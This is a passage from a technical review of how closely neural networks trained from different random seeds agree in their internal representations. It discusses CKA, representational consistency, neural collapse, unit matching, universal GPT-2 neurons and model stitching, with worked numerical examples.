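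The standard correction leaves out each image's dot product with itself. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses this debiased CKA as its main measure because adding noise to the activations raised ordinary CKA. However, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the debiased estimator can be arbitrarily low for perfectly aligned representations when it uses only a sample of the neurons. The paper proposes a correction for sampling both inputs and neurons. The problem affects brain recordings more than artificial networks, where a researcher can record every unit.

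### Class averages agree better than single images

CKA suggests fairly strong agreement between seeds. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) found less agreement in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, using a method from neuroscience. They trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The copies differed only in their starting weights and saw the training images in the same order. Their accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%.

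For each layer of each network, the study built a table of 499,500 distances, one between the activations for each pair of 1,000 test images (100 per class). The main measure was correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between two images' activation patterns. Representational consistency is the squared correlation between two networks' tables, and the study averaged it over all 45 pairs of networks.

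Consistency between seeds was high in the first layer and fell to 44% in the last. In a second architecture it fell to 71%. For comparison, Mehrer and colleagues also trained networks from the same seed on separate halves of the images in each class. Consistency dropped about as much as it did when they changed the starting weights.

Averaging the activations over each class before computing distances gave a very different result:

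| Last layer of All-CNN-C | Correlation distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Single images | 44% | 74% |
| Class averages | 88% | 95% |

Two seeds therefore largely agree that cats, for example, are closer to dogs than to trucks, but they agree much less about individual images. Averaging over a class cancels out noise, which could have raised consistency by itself. To control for this, Mehrer and colleagues averaged over random groups of images instead of classes, and consistency was significantly lower, with a 95% interval from 14% to 81%. When they compared only distances between images of the same class, consistency dropped with depth about as much as it did for all pairs of images.

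The last layer of All-CNN-C has ten feature maps, as many as there are classes, so it is closer to a layer of class scores than to the 64-unit or 512-unit penultimate layers discussed so far. This makes the low figure more surprising, because the task constrains class scores more than anything else in the network. However, the distances include every position in each map, and the same evidence could appear at different positions in two networks.

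Mehrer and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten copies of AlexNet, a larger network, trained on ImageNet. Consistency was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62%, and rose to 84% in the penultimate layer. So consistency doesn't always decline steadily with depth, and in large networks it can be high just before the classifier. However, they trained AlexNet with dropout, which raised consistency.

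Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies of All-CNN-C at each of nine dropout rates. Consistency in the last layer was 44% without dropout and peaked at 64.7% at a rate of 0.6. It rose to 67.8% when they also applied dropout during testing and averaged ten distance tables per network. They attribute the increase to dropout packing images more tightly around their class averages, which already agree across networks. At a rate of 0.8 the packing was tighter still, but consistency fell because the class averages agreed less (74%).

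Consistency was highest after the first pass through the training data, then declined, and the networks settled into separate, stable arrangements after about 50 passes. Consistency and test accuracy had a correlation of −0.91 across training, and Mehrer and colleagues conclude from this that task training increases individual differences. The decline is convincing, but the correlation adds little evidence, because any quantity that falls during training will correlate negatively with accuracy. The high initial consistency may reflect image properties, such as brightness, that dominate a barely trained network.

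Mehrer and colleagues recommend that neuroscientists treat networks like experimental participants and study groups of them. Their results support this for studies that compare distances, but they are weaker evidence for studies that use regression, where a linear map can correct some of the differences between networks first.

### Why distances can disagree when a linear map fits

Suppose two networks each record whether a photo shows a cat or a dog and whether the animal is indoors or outdoors.

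| Photo | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Dog indoors | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cat outdoors | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Dog outdoors | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |

A linear map that divides the first number by 4 and multiplies the second by 4 turns A into B exactly, so explained variance is 100% in both directions. But the two cats are close together in A, while in B the two indoor photos are. The correlation between the two sets of six distances is −0.44, which gives a representational consistency of 19%.

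Unequal stretching is one of several reasons for a low score. Correlation distance subtracts each image's average over units, so even a rotation can change it. Mehrer and colleagues reduced this problem by centring each unit over the images, as regression does, and consistency rose slightly. Squaring the correlation also lowers the score. A consistency of 44% corresponds to a correlation of 0.67, and the 74% for Euclidean distance corresponds to 0.86, which looks much closer to typical CKA values.

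Stretching may not explain much of the disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues found that rotations, which preserve Euclidean distances, fitted almost as well as general linear maps. If the same is true of All-CNN-C, the distances disagree mainly because the networks place some images differently in a way that a linear map would not correct. Mehrer and colleagues did not fit linear maps, so their data do not show whether this is the case.

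Agreement on neighbours is an easier standard to meet than agreement on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that different vision and language models agree much better on which samples are close together than on the exact distances. The paper compared different models rather than seeds, but Shi and colleagues' image classifiers trained without weight decay showed a similar pattern across seeds.

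### How much the class label explains

If two seeds share mainly class averages, the class labels may account for much of their explained variance, and in the extreme case for all of it. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes neural collapse, which occurs when training continues after a network already labels every training image correctly. Each class's penultimate activations converge towards their average. The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equal in length and equally spaced in angle, and the classifier's weights line up with them.

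For ten classes, complete collapse leaves ten points in nine dimensions, each pair separated by the same angle of about 96 degrees. Every network that reaches this state has the same arrangement, up to a rotation and an overall scale. A linear map between two such networks would explain 100% of the variance on the training images, and so would the class labels alone. This result would be guaranteed, so it would not show that the networks had learned anything in common beyond the labels.

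The class averages in the All-CNN-C networks had clearly not reached this state. If all classes were equally far apart, the distances between their averages would not vary, so the 88% could not measure a shared pattern in them.

To find out what the label explains in a real network, split the variance into two parts. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, defines the between-class covariance *Σ_B*, which describes how the class averages spread around the overall mean, and the within-class covariance *Σ_W*, which describes how images spread around their class average. With equally many images per class, regressing the activations on the labels predicts each image by its class average and explains the share

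*s = tr(Σ_B) / (tr(Σ_B) + tr(Σ_W))*,

where tr adds up the variances of all units.

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, measured nearly this quantity in ResNet-50 on the ImageNet training set, after scaling each image's activations to length one. With the usual softmax cross-entropy loss, 35% of the variance in the penultimate layer lay between classes. With a squared-error loss the share was 85%, although accuracy was almost the same (77.0% and 77.2%). Seven other losses and regularisers gave shares of 42% to 64%. Each figure is an average over eight training runs, and the values hardly varied between runs.

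Two ResNet-50 networks trained with squared error could therefore reach an explained variance of about 85% while sharing nothing except the labels. With cross-entropy, the labels would contribute much less. Explained variance can be compared between networks with different losses only if the study also reports how much the labels alone explain.

These figures do not apply directly to CIFAR. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Kornblith, Chen and colleagues stopped training early to get the best accuracy on held-out images. CIFAR networks often train until they label almost every training image correctly, which favours collapse. Class separation is usually weaker on test images, though. Nobody seems to have published the label baseline together with explained variance for pairs of CIFAR networks.

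We can still work out what different baselines would imply. If a linear map explains a share *R²* of the total variance and the label explains *s*, the map must explain at least (*R²* − *s*)/(1 − *s*) of the variance within classes. This is because the unexplained part, 1 − *R²*, is largest relative to the within-class variance when all of it lies there. The rotation results of Li and Ni imply an explained variance of at least 81% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100, which gives the following minimums:

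| Variance explained by the label | Within-class minimum, CIFAR-10 | Within-class minimum, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 71% | 48% |
| 50% | 62% | 32% |
| 65% | 46% | 3% |
| 80% | 5% | none |

The same explained variance between two seeds is possible whether they share a lot of detail within classes or almost none. They must share a lot if the label explains about a third of the variance, as in the ImageNet networks trained with cross-entropy, but might share almost none if it explains 80%.

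Some evidence suggests that seeds share detail within classes. Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately for the images of each CIFAR-10 class, so that differences between class averages could not contribute. The result was similar to CKA on all images. This is somewhat at odds with the low within-class consistency that Mehrer and colleagues found, but the two studies used different architectures and measures. CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance and, unlike the consistency measure, is not squared.

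Activations within a class can also contain real structure that is absent from the labels. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) merged classes of CIFAR-10, for example airplane with dog, and trained networks on the merged labels. Under neural collapse, airplanes and dogs should have the same last-layer activations. The activations did move closer together, but images from the same original class remained closer to each other than to the rest of the merged class. Since this structure comes from the images, a network trained from a second seed could well learn it too.

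The features two networks share within a class may still be closely related to the task. Some cats look more like dogs than others, and two good classifiers will often give the same cats higher dog scores. This agreement counts as within-class variance, but it lies in the nine directions that determine the class scores. Regressing one network's activations on both the labels and the other network's class scores would show how much agreement remains outside those directions.

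Even strongly collapsed networks differ somewhat between seeds. Truong and Phan trained networks from five seeds on MNIST, first with cross-entropy and then with squared error to induce collapse. They used a fitted rotation to attach one network's classifier to another's activations, then compared the resulting class scores with the original ones. The relative error was about 13% for pairs among the first three seeds and up to 19% among all five.

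They then tested whether these differences were specific to each network. For every pair, they averaged the transferred classifier's scores over each class, giving a 10×10 table, and removed what all the transferred classifiers had in common. Using tables from one set of images, they could identify the right classifier on a separate set in all 20 cases. Using accuracy on each class, they did no better than chance. The remaining differences were small but systematic, and they were visible even in the class averages, where seeds otherwise agree best.

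## Matching neurons and groups of neurons across seeds

A linear map between two networks can mix all the units of a layer, so high explained variance doesn't show whether single units have counterparts in the other network. Li and colleagues, who coined the term "convergent learning", looked for those counterparts directly. They trained four networks on ImageNet from different starting weights, using an architecture close to AlexNet (five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, then three fully connected layers). The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

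### One partner per unit

Li and colleagues treated each feature map as one unit and recorded its activations at every position across all ImageNet validation images. They then correlated each unit with every unit in the same layer of another network. Correlation is useful here because it doesn't depend on scale, and similar units can differ a lot in how strongly they activate. One conv2 unit that responds to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in two other networks averaged about 27.

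Li and colleagues paired units across networks in two ways. The first matches each unit with the unit in the other network that it correlates with most, even if several units share the same match. The second is one-to-one and maximises the sum of the correlations. Most units with a strong match got the same partner either way. Where the partners differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. They suggest that networks may use different numbers of units to detect the same feature. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

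In conv1, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in conv1, 37% in conv2, 63% in conv3, 92% in conv4 and 75% in conv5. This threshold is lenient because a partner with a correlation of 0.5 explains only 25% of a unit's variance. Matching by mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships, gave similar pairs, so non-linearity probably doesn't fully explain the missing partners.

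### A few partners per unit

A unit that matches no single unit in another network may still be a weighted sum of several of that network's units. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear map from one network's layer to the other's, using the same weights at every position. They added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many weights to zero. With a strong penalty, the map must predict each unit from only a few units in the other network.

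We can approximately convert the published prediction errors to explained variances. Li and colleagues scaled the activations so that a map of all zeros should have an average squared error of about 1. Under the strongest penalty, which should force the map close to zero, the errors were instead 0.48 to 0.52, probably because the loss included a factor of ½, as squared-error losses often do. If so, an error of 0.5 means that the map explains nothing, and explained variance is roughly 1 minus twice the error. The percentages below depend on this inference.

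| Layer | Error without penalty | Implied EV | Lowest error with a penalty | Implied EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 66% | 0.162 | 68% |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 26% | 0.337 | 33% |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 13% | 0.383 | 23% |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 4% | 0.423 | 15% |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 3% | 0.436 | 13% |

In the first two layers, a few units in one network provided most of the accuracy in predicting each unit in the other. With a suitable penalty, the conv1 map used an average of 4.7 of the 96 units per prediction and had an error of 0.235, or about 53% explained variance. The conv2 map used 2.5 of 256 units and explained about 22%, compared with 26% without a penalty. Li and colleagues describe this as a mixture of a local code, in which single units recur across networks, and a slightly distributed one, in which small groups of units recur.

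They warn against drawing strong conclusions from conv3 to conv5, because the high errors could reflect either unique features or a poor fit. A poor fit seems more likely, because adding a mild penalty reduced the error in every layer. If the map without a penalty had been fully fitted, its error on the same data could not have been larger than the error with a penalty. Overfitting could explain the larger error on new images, but it is unlikely because each unit had at most 384 predictors and ImageNet supplies a huge number of image positions. More likely, training stopped too early, after 4,500 steps.

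The pairing results support this. A quarter of conv5 units have a partner with a correlation above 0.5, so those partners alone explain at least 6% of the layer's variance on average. A linear map using all 256 units should explain more, but the map without a penalty explained only about 3%.

Li and colleagues also used clustering to look for groups of units that correspond across networks. In conv2, for example, four units in one network and three in another all respond to green objects. They conclude that units learn to span low-dimensional subspaces common to several networks, although the individual units differ. The evidence is mostly pictures of matched groups, and it is much stronger for conv1 and conv2 than for the deeper layers.

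### Groups that predict each other

Wang and colleagues formally defined a match between groups of units. A group *X* in one network and a group *Y* in the same layer of another form an *ε*-match if weighted sums of *Y*'s units can predict every unit in *X* with a relative error of at most *ε*, and vice versa. The relative error is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the unit's activation vector.

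The union of two matches is also a match, because adding predictors never makes the best fit worse. Each pair of layers therefore has one maximum match that contains all the others. Wang and colleagues use the share of both layers' units that belong to this maximum match as their similarity score.

Their algorithm finds the maximum match by starting with all units in both layers and repeatedly removing any that the remaining units in the other layer cannot predict within *ε*. It stops when there are no more units to remove.

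For example, let *a*, *b* and *p* be uncorrelated signals of equal strength. Network A has the units *x₁ = a* and *x₂ = b*. Network B has *y₁ = (a + b)/√2* and *y₂ = 0.8(a − b)/√2 + 0.6p*, where *p* is something that only B detects. With *ε* = 0.5, the relative errors are:

| Unit | All units present | After removing *y₂* | After removing *x₁* and *x₂* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x₁* | 0.42 | 0.71 | removed |
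| *x₂* | 0.42 | 0.71 | removed |
| *y₁* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *y₂* | 0.60 | removed | removed |

Only *y₂* fails in the first round. But *x₁* and *x₂* can't be predicted well enough without *y₂*, so they fail in the next round, which leaves nothing to predict *y₁*. The maximum match is empty and the similarity score is 0%, even though a linear map explains 82% of the variance in either direction. With *ε* = 0.6, every unit passes in the first round and the score is 100%.

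Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds for each of several VGG and ResNet designs, mostly on CIFAR-10 but also on ImageNet. The maximum match was very small in most convolutional layers, and almost empty in deep networks. It was larger near the input and sometimes near the output.

They attribute the agreement near the input partly to the small number of weights in each early filter. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has only 27 weights, while VGG's first layer has 64 filters, so before the ReLU all 64 outputs are weighted sums of the same 27 pixel values, plus a constant. If each network's filters span all 27 dimensions, a linear map can perfectly predict one network's outputs from the other's, whatever the networks have learned. The ReLU breaks this relation, but high agreement in the first layer is still weak evidence of shared learning.

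They argue that networks match near the output because two accurate networks must have similar class scores, and so similar activations just before them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the scores for ten classes fix at most nine directions in the activations. Similar scores would bring most units in a wide layer into the match only if the activity of those units lay mainly in those directions.

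Wang and colleagues also looked for simple matches, which do not break down into smaller ones. They found few small ones, even in layers near the input or output, and concluded that almost no single units or small groups learn similar representations. Li and colleagues did find near-perfect pairs in conv1, but the two studies set very different standards for a match.

### Converting *ε* into explained variance

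For activations centred on their mean, the relative error is √(1 − *R²*), so a unit passes the test only if *R²* is at least 1 − *ε²*:

| *ε* | Explained variance needed | Correlation needed from a single partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.995 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 0.80 |

A pair of units with a correlation of 0.9 is a strong match by the standard of Li and colleagues, but it does not count as a match at *ε* = 0.3.

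Dong and colleagues measured mean explained variances of 63.4% to 87.5% on CIFAR-10, which correspond to relative errors of about 0.6 to 0.35. Units with errors that large would fail a strict *ε*, and removing them could cause other units that had passed to fail. Two networks can therefore have high explained variance and an almost empty maximum match.

The conversion is slightly too strict for the published scores because Wang and colleagues don't subtract the mean from activations. A unit's mean activation therefore adds to the length of its activation vector, which lowers the relative error if the other network can reproduce a constant. For a ReLU unit whose input is normally distributed around zero, the error is about 17% lower, so an explained variance of 63.4% corresponds to an error of about 0.5.

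Even with this correction, the score can jump from 0% to 100% when *ε* changes slightly, which is its main problem. Explained variance is more informative about how closely two layers agree overall. The maximum match has a narrower use, which is to identify the units that would still be predictable if we could use only other matched units as predictors. Wang and colleagues ask whether their results mean that the networks learn completely different representations or that subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity.

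### What the two papers say about linear equivalence

Dong and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that networks from different seeds mostly have non-equivalent representations. They write that the four AlexNet-style networks differ largely in one-to-one, one-to-many and many-to-many mappings, and that the differences grow with depth.

The one-to-one results of Li and colleagues do show large differences between networks. But their many-to-many comparison is the closest to linear equivalence, and from it they conclude nearly the opposite, that the networks share subspaces but not the units that span them. The claim about depth is also poorly supported for linear maps, because it depends on fits that Li and colleagues did not trust. They also report matches only for convolutional layers, whereas Dong and colleagues are interested in the penultimate layer.

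Dong and colleagues make a logical error in interpreting Wang and colleagues. They write that a linear map can approximate only the units in the maximum match to within *ε*, and infer that most units have no reasonable linear approximation. But in the four-unit example, three units can be approximated to within *ε* using the whole other layer, and none of them is in the maximum match. An approximation can also be reasonable without meeting a strict *ε*, since a unit with 85% of its variance explained would fail at *ε* = 0.3.

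The two papers are better evidence against unit-by-unit equivalence than against approximate linear equivalence. Dong and colleagues' own measurements of explained variance fit the idea of partly shared subspaces better than their summary of the earlier work does.

### Testing whether individual units matter

The best one-to-one pairing may produce fairly high correlations even when units have no true counterparts in the other network. If two layers have most of their activity in the same few directions, many units will be correlated just because they vary along those directions. Li and colleagues did not control for this.

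Kapoor and colleagues tested whether individual units have special status when they compared ResNet and VGG networks across seeds. They paired the units of two networks one to one, then applied a random rotation to one network's activations and repeated the pairing. The rotation preserves the subspace and all distances between images but replaces each unit with a random mixture of units. If the original units have no special status, the matching score should stay about the same after the rotation.

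The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the layers of each ImageNet network, where a score is the correlation after pairing:

| Network | Original units | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 |

In every ImageNet layer, the original units matched better than the rotated ones, by a reported 3% to 202%. These percentages are presumably relative to the rotated score, since a score cannot fall by more than 100%. The original score would then be about three times the rotated score in the most extreme layer. Differences on CIFAR-100 were smaller, from −3% to 64%.

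This is good evidence that seeds agree on some individual units beyond what a shared subspace would produce. Kapoor and colleagues call the correspondence between units strong, which fits some layers better than others. The scores decline with depth, and a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 explains less than a tenth of the variance. In some layers the scores are also high after rotation, so much of the apparent agreement between units may come from the shared subspace.

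Like Li and colleagues, Kapoor and colleagues compared activations at matching positions, but their correlations for deeper layers imply an explained variance of at least 25%. Li and colleagues' results without a penalty imply only 3% or 4% for conv4 and conv5. The architectures differ, but the gap is probably partly due to an incomplete fit by Li and colleagues.

Rotations fitted almost as well as general linear maps for the convolutional networks. In brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs, however, Kapoor and colleagues found that general linear maps between people fitted substantially better than rotations, and that one-to-one matching of small brain regions did nearly as well as rotations. Comparing two seeds of one architecture may therefore not be a reliable way to learn what kind of map links two brains.

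### Why ReLU units can line up

Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the ReLU makes individual units special, because most rotations would produce negative activations. A rotation that keeps every possible non-negative activation pattern non-negative can only reorder the units. Real activations don't include every such pattern, so other rotations might be possible in practice, but the constraint still favours the original units.

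Results from vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, support this explanation. Kapoor and colleagues compared the vector that summarises the whole image at each layer. No ReLU acts on this vector, and randomly rotating it did not detectably change the one-to-one score. Rotations still aligned the transformers nearly as well as general linear maps did, so networks from different seeds shared much of their geometry but not their individual units.

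Yamins and Nayebi prove that linear agreement can imply unit-level agreement. Suppose two ReLU networks are exactly linearly related just before the ReLU in two successive layers, and every unit in the earlier layer switches on for some inputs and off for others, and affects the next layer. Then each unit in that earlier layer must have its own counterpart in the other network, up to a change of scale, because a ReLU unit's output bends sharply where it switches on, and a linear map cannot remove or move that bend.

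A two-unit layer shows how a ReLU can lower explained variance. Suppose the inputs to network A's ReLUs are two independent, normally distributed signals *z₁* and *z₂* with mean 0 and variance 1, and the inputs to network B's are *(z₁ + z₂)/√2* and *(z₁ − z₂)/√2*. A linear map converts one pair exactly into the other, so explained variance is 100% before the ReLU. After it, A's outputs bend where *z₁* or *z₂* is zero, while B's bend where *z₁* equals *z₂* or −*z₂*. A linear map from B's outputs then explains 82% of the variance in A's first unit and 57% in its second, or about 70% on average. Explained variance can therefore be as low as 70% after a ReLU even when the two networks' inputs to it are perfectly linearly related.

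Real networks show a similar pattern. Yamins and Nayebi reproduce a measurement by Thobani and colleagues, who compared AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds. The networks were close to linearly related before each layer's non-linear step and much less so after it. The next layer's weighted sums made the relationship closer to linear again, apparently by suppressing directions specific to one seed. Li and colleagues measured activations after the ReLU, which may have lowered their explained variance even where the fits succeeded.

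The exact theorem would apply only if the linear relation were perfect. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version that tolerates errors, but it contains a constant that depends on the networks being compared, so it doesn't predict what share of units should match in a given CIFAR network. The requirement that every unit be used also matters, because a wide layer may contain units that the task doesn't need, and those units can differ freely between seeds.

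### Agreement during training and on altered images

Kapoor and colleagues tracked the rotation score over the first ten passes through the training data. Most of the eventual agreement had appeared after one pass, well before accuracy peaked. In some cases the score then fell slightly, much as Mehrer and colleagues found for distances between images. The score hardly changed for the earliest layers, because they already agreed before training. Kapoor and colleagues point out that these layers compute nearly linear functions of the pixels even with random weights.

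Kapoor and colleagues also compared partly trained networks with fully trained ones, to check whether two networks agree early only because they pass through the same temporary stage on the way to different solutions. Most of the agreement again appeared within the first pass, so the early features seem to be similar to the final ones.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared images, architecture and early training dynamics drive the agreement, and that the final solution to the task does not. The timing alone cannot establish this, because one pass through ImageNet covers more than a million labelled images, enough to learn a lot about the task, and they did not measure when in that pass the agreement arose. Their ResNet-50 networks trained without labels provide better support. These also reached most of their agreement in the first pass, so class labels are not necessary for it.

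On the altered ImageNet pictures, agreement dropped only in the later layers. Early layers agreed about as well as on ordinary test images, and their agreement on a set of pictures was only weakly related to the networks' accuracy on that set. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that early layers detect edges and textures, which survive most alterations, while later layers depend on combinations specific to the training images. If so, agreement on CIFAR test images is weak evidence of how similarly two penultimate layers respond to very different pictures.

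### Universal neurons in language models

Studies of language models have applied a stricter test to individual units. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five seeds of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each other model, subtracted the highest correlation with a randomly mixed set of neurons, and averaged the differences. They called a neuron universal if the result exceeded 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in the small GPT-2. Universal neurons were rarely active but occasionally responded very strongly, which gave them high kurtosis. Dong and colleagues concluded the opposite for image classifiers, that more selective units agree less across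 seeds. A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), followed universal neurons through training in five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% were still universal at later checkpoints. Disabling them significantly increased the models' prediction error.

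## Whether one network can use another's features through a linear map

Explained variance weights each direction of activity by its variance, but a network's later layers may depend on some directions and ignore others. Suppose network B tells cats from dogs with two penultimate units. The first tracks the brightness of the photo. It has a variance of 99, has nothing to do with the animal, and gets no weight in the classifier. The second is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, so with equally many of each its variance is 1. The classifier uses only its sign. Now replace B's activations with the best linear predictions from another network:

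| What the other network records | Explained variance of B | Accuracy of B's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness only | 99% | 50% |
| Cat or dog only | 1% | 100% |

The first map misses only one low-variance direction, but that direction determines the label. B's classifier still works with the second map, even though that map misses almost all of the variance, because the classifier doesn't use the missing part.

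A more direct test, called stitching, is to feed the predicted activations into B and count its mistakes. It can be done at any layer.

### How to stitch two networks

1. Train networks A and B, then freeze all their weights.
2. Cut both at the same layer. Keep A's early layers and B's late layers.
3. Insert a small map between the two halves. For a fully connected layer this is a matrix plus a constant. For a convolutional layer it is a 1×1 convolution, which applies one matrix at every position.
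4. Train only the map, usually to minimise the combined network's classification loss on the training images (the task loss).
5. Measure the combined network's error on test images and subtract the error of the intact network B. The difference is the stitching penalty.

The halves do not work together without a map, because A's units are in a different order from B's. When Csiszárik and colleagues joined two seeds of their ten-layer CIFAR-10 network directly, the average cross-entropy with B's own outputs was 6.99, which is worse than the 2.30 they would have got by giving every class a probability of 10%.

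The map also has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. A 1×1 convolution between two layers with 64 feature maps each has only 4,160 parameters.

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers to test whether two representations capture the same visual information. The comparisons included two convolutional networks with different weights.

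### Two seeds at every layer

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) applied the test to networks trained from different random seeds. They trained a pair on CIFAR-10 for each of six architectures: ResNet-18, versions of it half and twice as wide, the much deeper ResNet-164, a plain convolutional network and a vision transformer. They could stitch each pair at every layer they tried, with a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave a similar result. Bansal and colleagues call this property stitching connectivity and conjecture that it holds for almost all networks that ordinary training produces.

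A well-trained ResNet-18 usually mislabels about 5% of CIFAR-10 test images, so the worst-case loss of three percentage points would increase its mistakes by more than half. The loss is still small compared with the 90% error of random guessing.

As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of an untrained network to the late layers of a trained one. The penalty was high when the networks were joined at a late layer, so the linear map cannot make up for many untrained layers. Joining them near the input produced only a low penalty, so successful stitching there is little evidence that two networks learned similar features.

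Centred kernel alignment between networks trained from different seeds was less consistent. It varied with the architecture and could be as low as 0. Bansal and colleagues argue that differences that don't matter lower such scores. They give the example of adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation. If the original has 64 uncorrelated units and all coordinates have equal variance, alignment between the two versions is √(64/1,064), or about 0.25, even though a stitching map can discard the noise.

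This objection applies to explained variance in only one direction. The extended version predicts 100% of the variance in the original, but the original predicts only 6% of the variance in the extended version. That 6% would be misleading if the later layers ignored the noise.

### Linear maps between different architectures

If a linear map can connect networks with different designs, we might expect it to connect two seeds of one design as well. McNeely-White and colleagues fitted maps between the last hidden layers of ten ImageNet networks, using ridge regression on the activations alone. The fit used neither the image labels nor the networks' classifiers. They then passed the mapped activations to the second network's classifier:

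| Features from | Classifier from | Accuracy before mapping | After mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-Large | ResNet-v2-152 | 82.94% | 82.47% |
| ResNet-v2-152 | PNASNet-Large | 78.70% | 75.45% |
| Inception-v1 | PNASNet-Large | 71.06% | 65.41% |
| Untrained PNASNet-Large | PNASNet-Large | 0.07% | 5.47% |

"Before mapping" is the accuracy of the feature network with its own classifier. Over all pairs of trained networks, the median loss after mapping was 1.90% of that accuracy, and the largest was 11.6%.

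McNeely-White and colleagues take this as strong evidence that each network learns features that the others also learn, some of them in a better version. But the first row shows that accuracy doesn't measure how faithfully the map copies activations. ResNet-v2-152's own features score 78.70% with its classifier, so a perfect copy would too. The mapped PNASNet features score 82.47%, so they must differ from ResNet's in ways that affect the label.

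They repeated the experiment with four face-recognition networks that differed in architecture, training data or both. Each network turns a photo into a list of 512 activations, and at test time the angle between two lists is used, without a classifier, to decide whether the photos show the same person. To test the linear map, they passed one photo through one network and then the map, and the other photo through a second network. Accuracy was 98.70% to 99.47% when both photos went through the same network and 98.07% to 98.98% with the map, a loss of at most 1.0%. When the photos went through different networks without the map, accuracy was close to chance.

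The face result is harder to dismiss, because the test people could differ from those in the training data and there was no fixed set of classes for the map to use. However, the fit used identity labels to match different photos of the same person, so it rewarded agreement about who was in the picture, not about pose or lighting.

Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, studied separately trained models that match images with text, and found that a rotation approximately maps one model's representations onto another's. They fitted the rotation on images only, yet it also aligned the models' representations of text, which a map that had merely memorised its fitting data would not do. However, these models differ in far more than their seeds, and unlike CIFAR classifiers, they are trained to tie images to text.

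### A map can succeed without matching features

McNeely-White and colleagues also proved that high accuracy after a linear map need not mean similar features. Write the class scores of the two networks as *C_A f_A* and *C_B f_B*, where *f* is the list of penultimate activations, with a 1 added for the constant, and *C* is the classifier's matrix. If the rows of *C_B* are linearly independent, define

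*M = C_B⁺ C_A*,

where ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. Then *C_B M f_A = C_A f_A* for every image. The combined network gives exactly A's scores, whatever B's features are.

The map does this by computing A's class scores and then producing activations that B's classifier turns back into those scores. Suppose B's classifier takes the cat score from unit 1 and the dog score from unit 2. The map puts A's cat score in unit 1 and A's dog score in unit 2, regardless of what those units normally respond to. As McNeely-White and colleagues point out, this would work even if B produced random features for each image.

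This is a serious problem for stitching at the penultimate layer, where Dong and colleagues measured explained variance. The condition requires at least as many units as classes, which all six of their designs have. A map trained on the task loss can therefore always match A's accuracy at that layer, so a low penalty is no evidence that the features agree. McNeely-White and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their maps to activations without using the classifiers.

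At earlier layers, the proof doesn't apply because B's remaining layers are non-linear, but similar failures occur. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built cases in which two networks clearly rely on different information. They coloured the backgrounds of MNIST digits and trained one ResNet-18 to classify the digit when the colours were random, and another to classify the colour when the digits were random. Then they stitched the colour network to the digit network using images in which colour and digit always agreed. At every layer they tried, the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

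The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, they trained a network on plain patches of colour, with no digits, and stitched it to one trained on grey digits, again using only the patches. Accuracy was 100% at every layer.

They also replaced the first network with synthetic activations, made by drawing random vectors as class centres and adding noise around each. They stitched these to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The intact ResNet-50 labels 76.13% of real images correctly. The combined network labelled the synthetic activations correctly 4% to 5% of the time at the two earliest cuts, 97% at the third and 100% at all later ones.

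Smith and colleagues think that stitching succeeds in these cases mainly because the activations form well-separated clusters, one per class, and a linear map can assign each cluster to whichever label the task requires. When they added more noise around the cluster centres, the clusters overlapped and accuracy fell. They also stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This worked too, especially in later layers.

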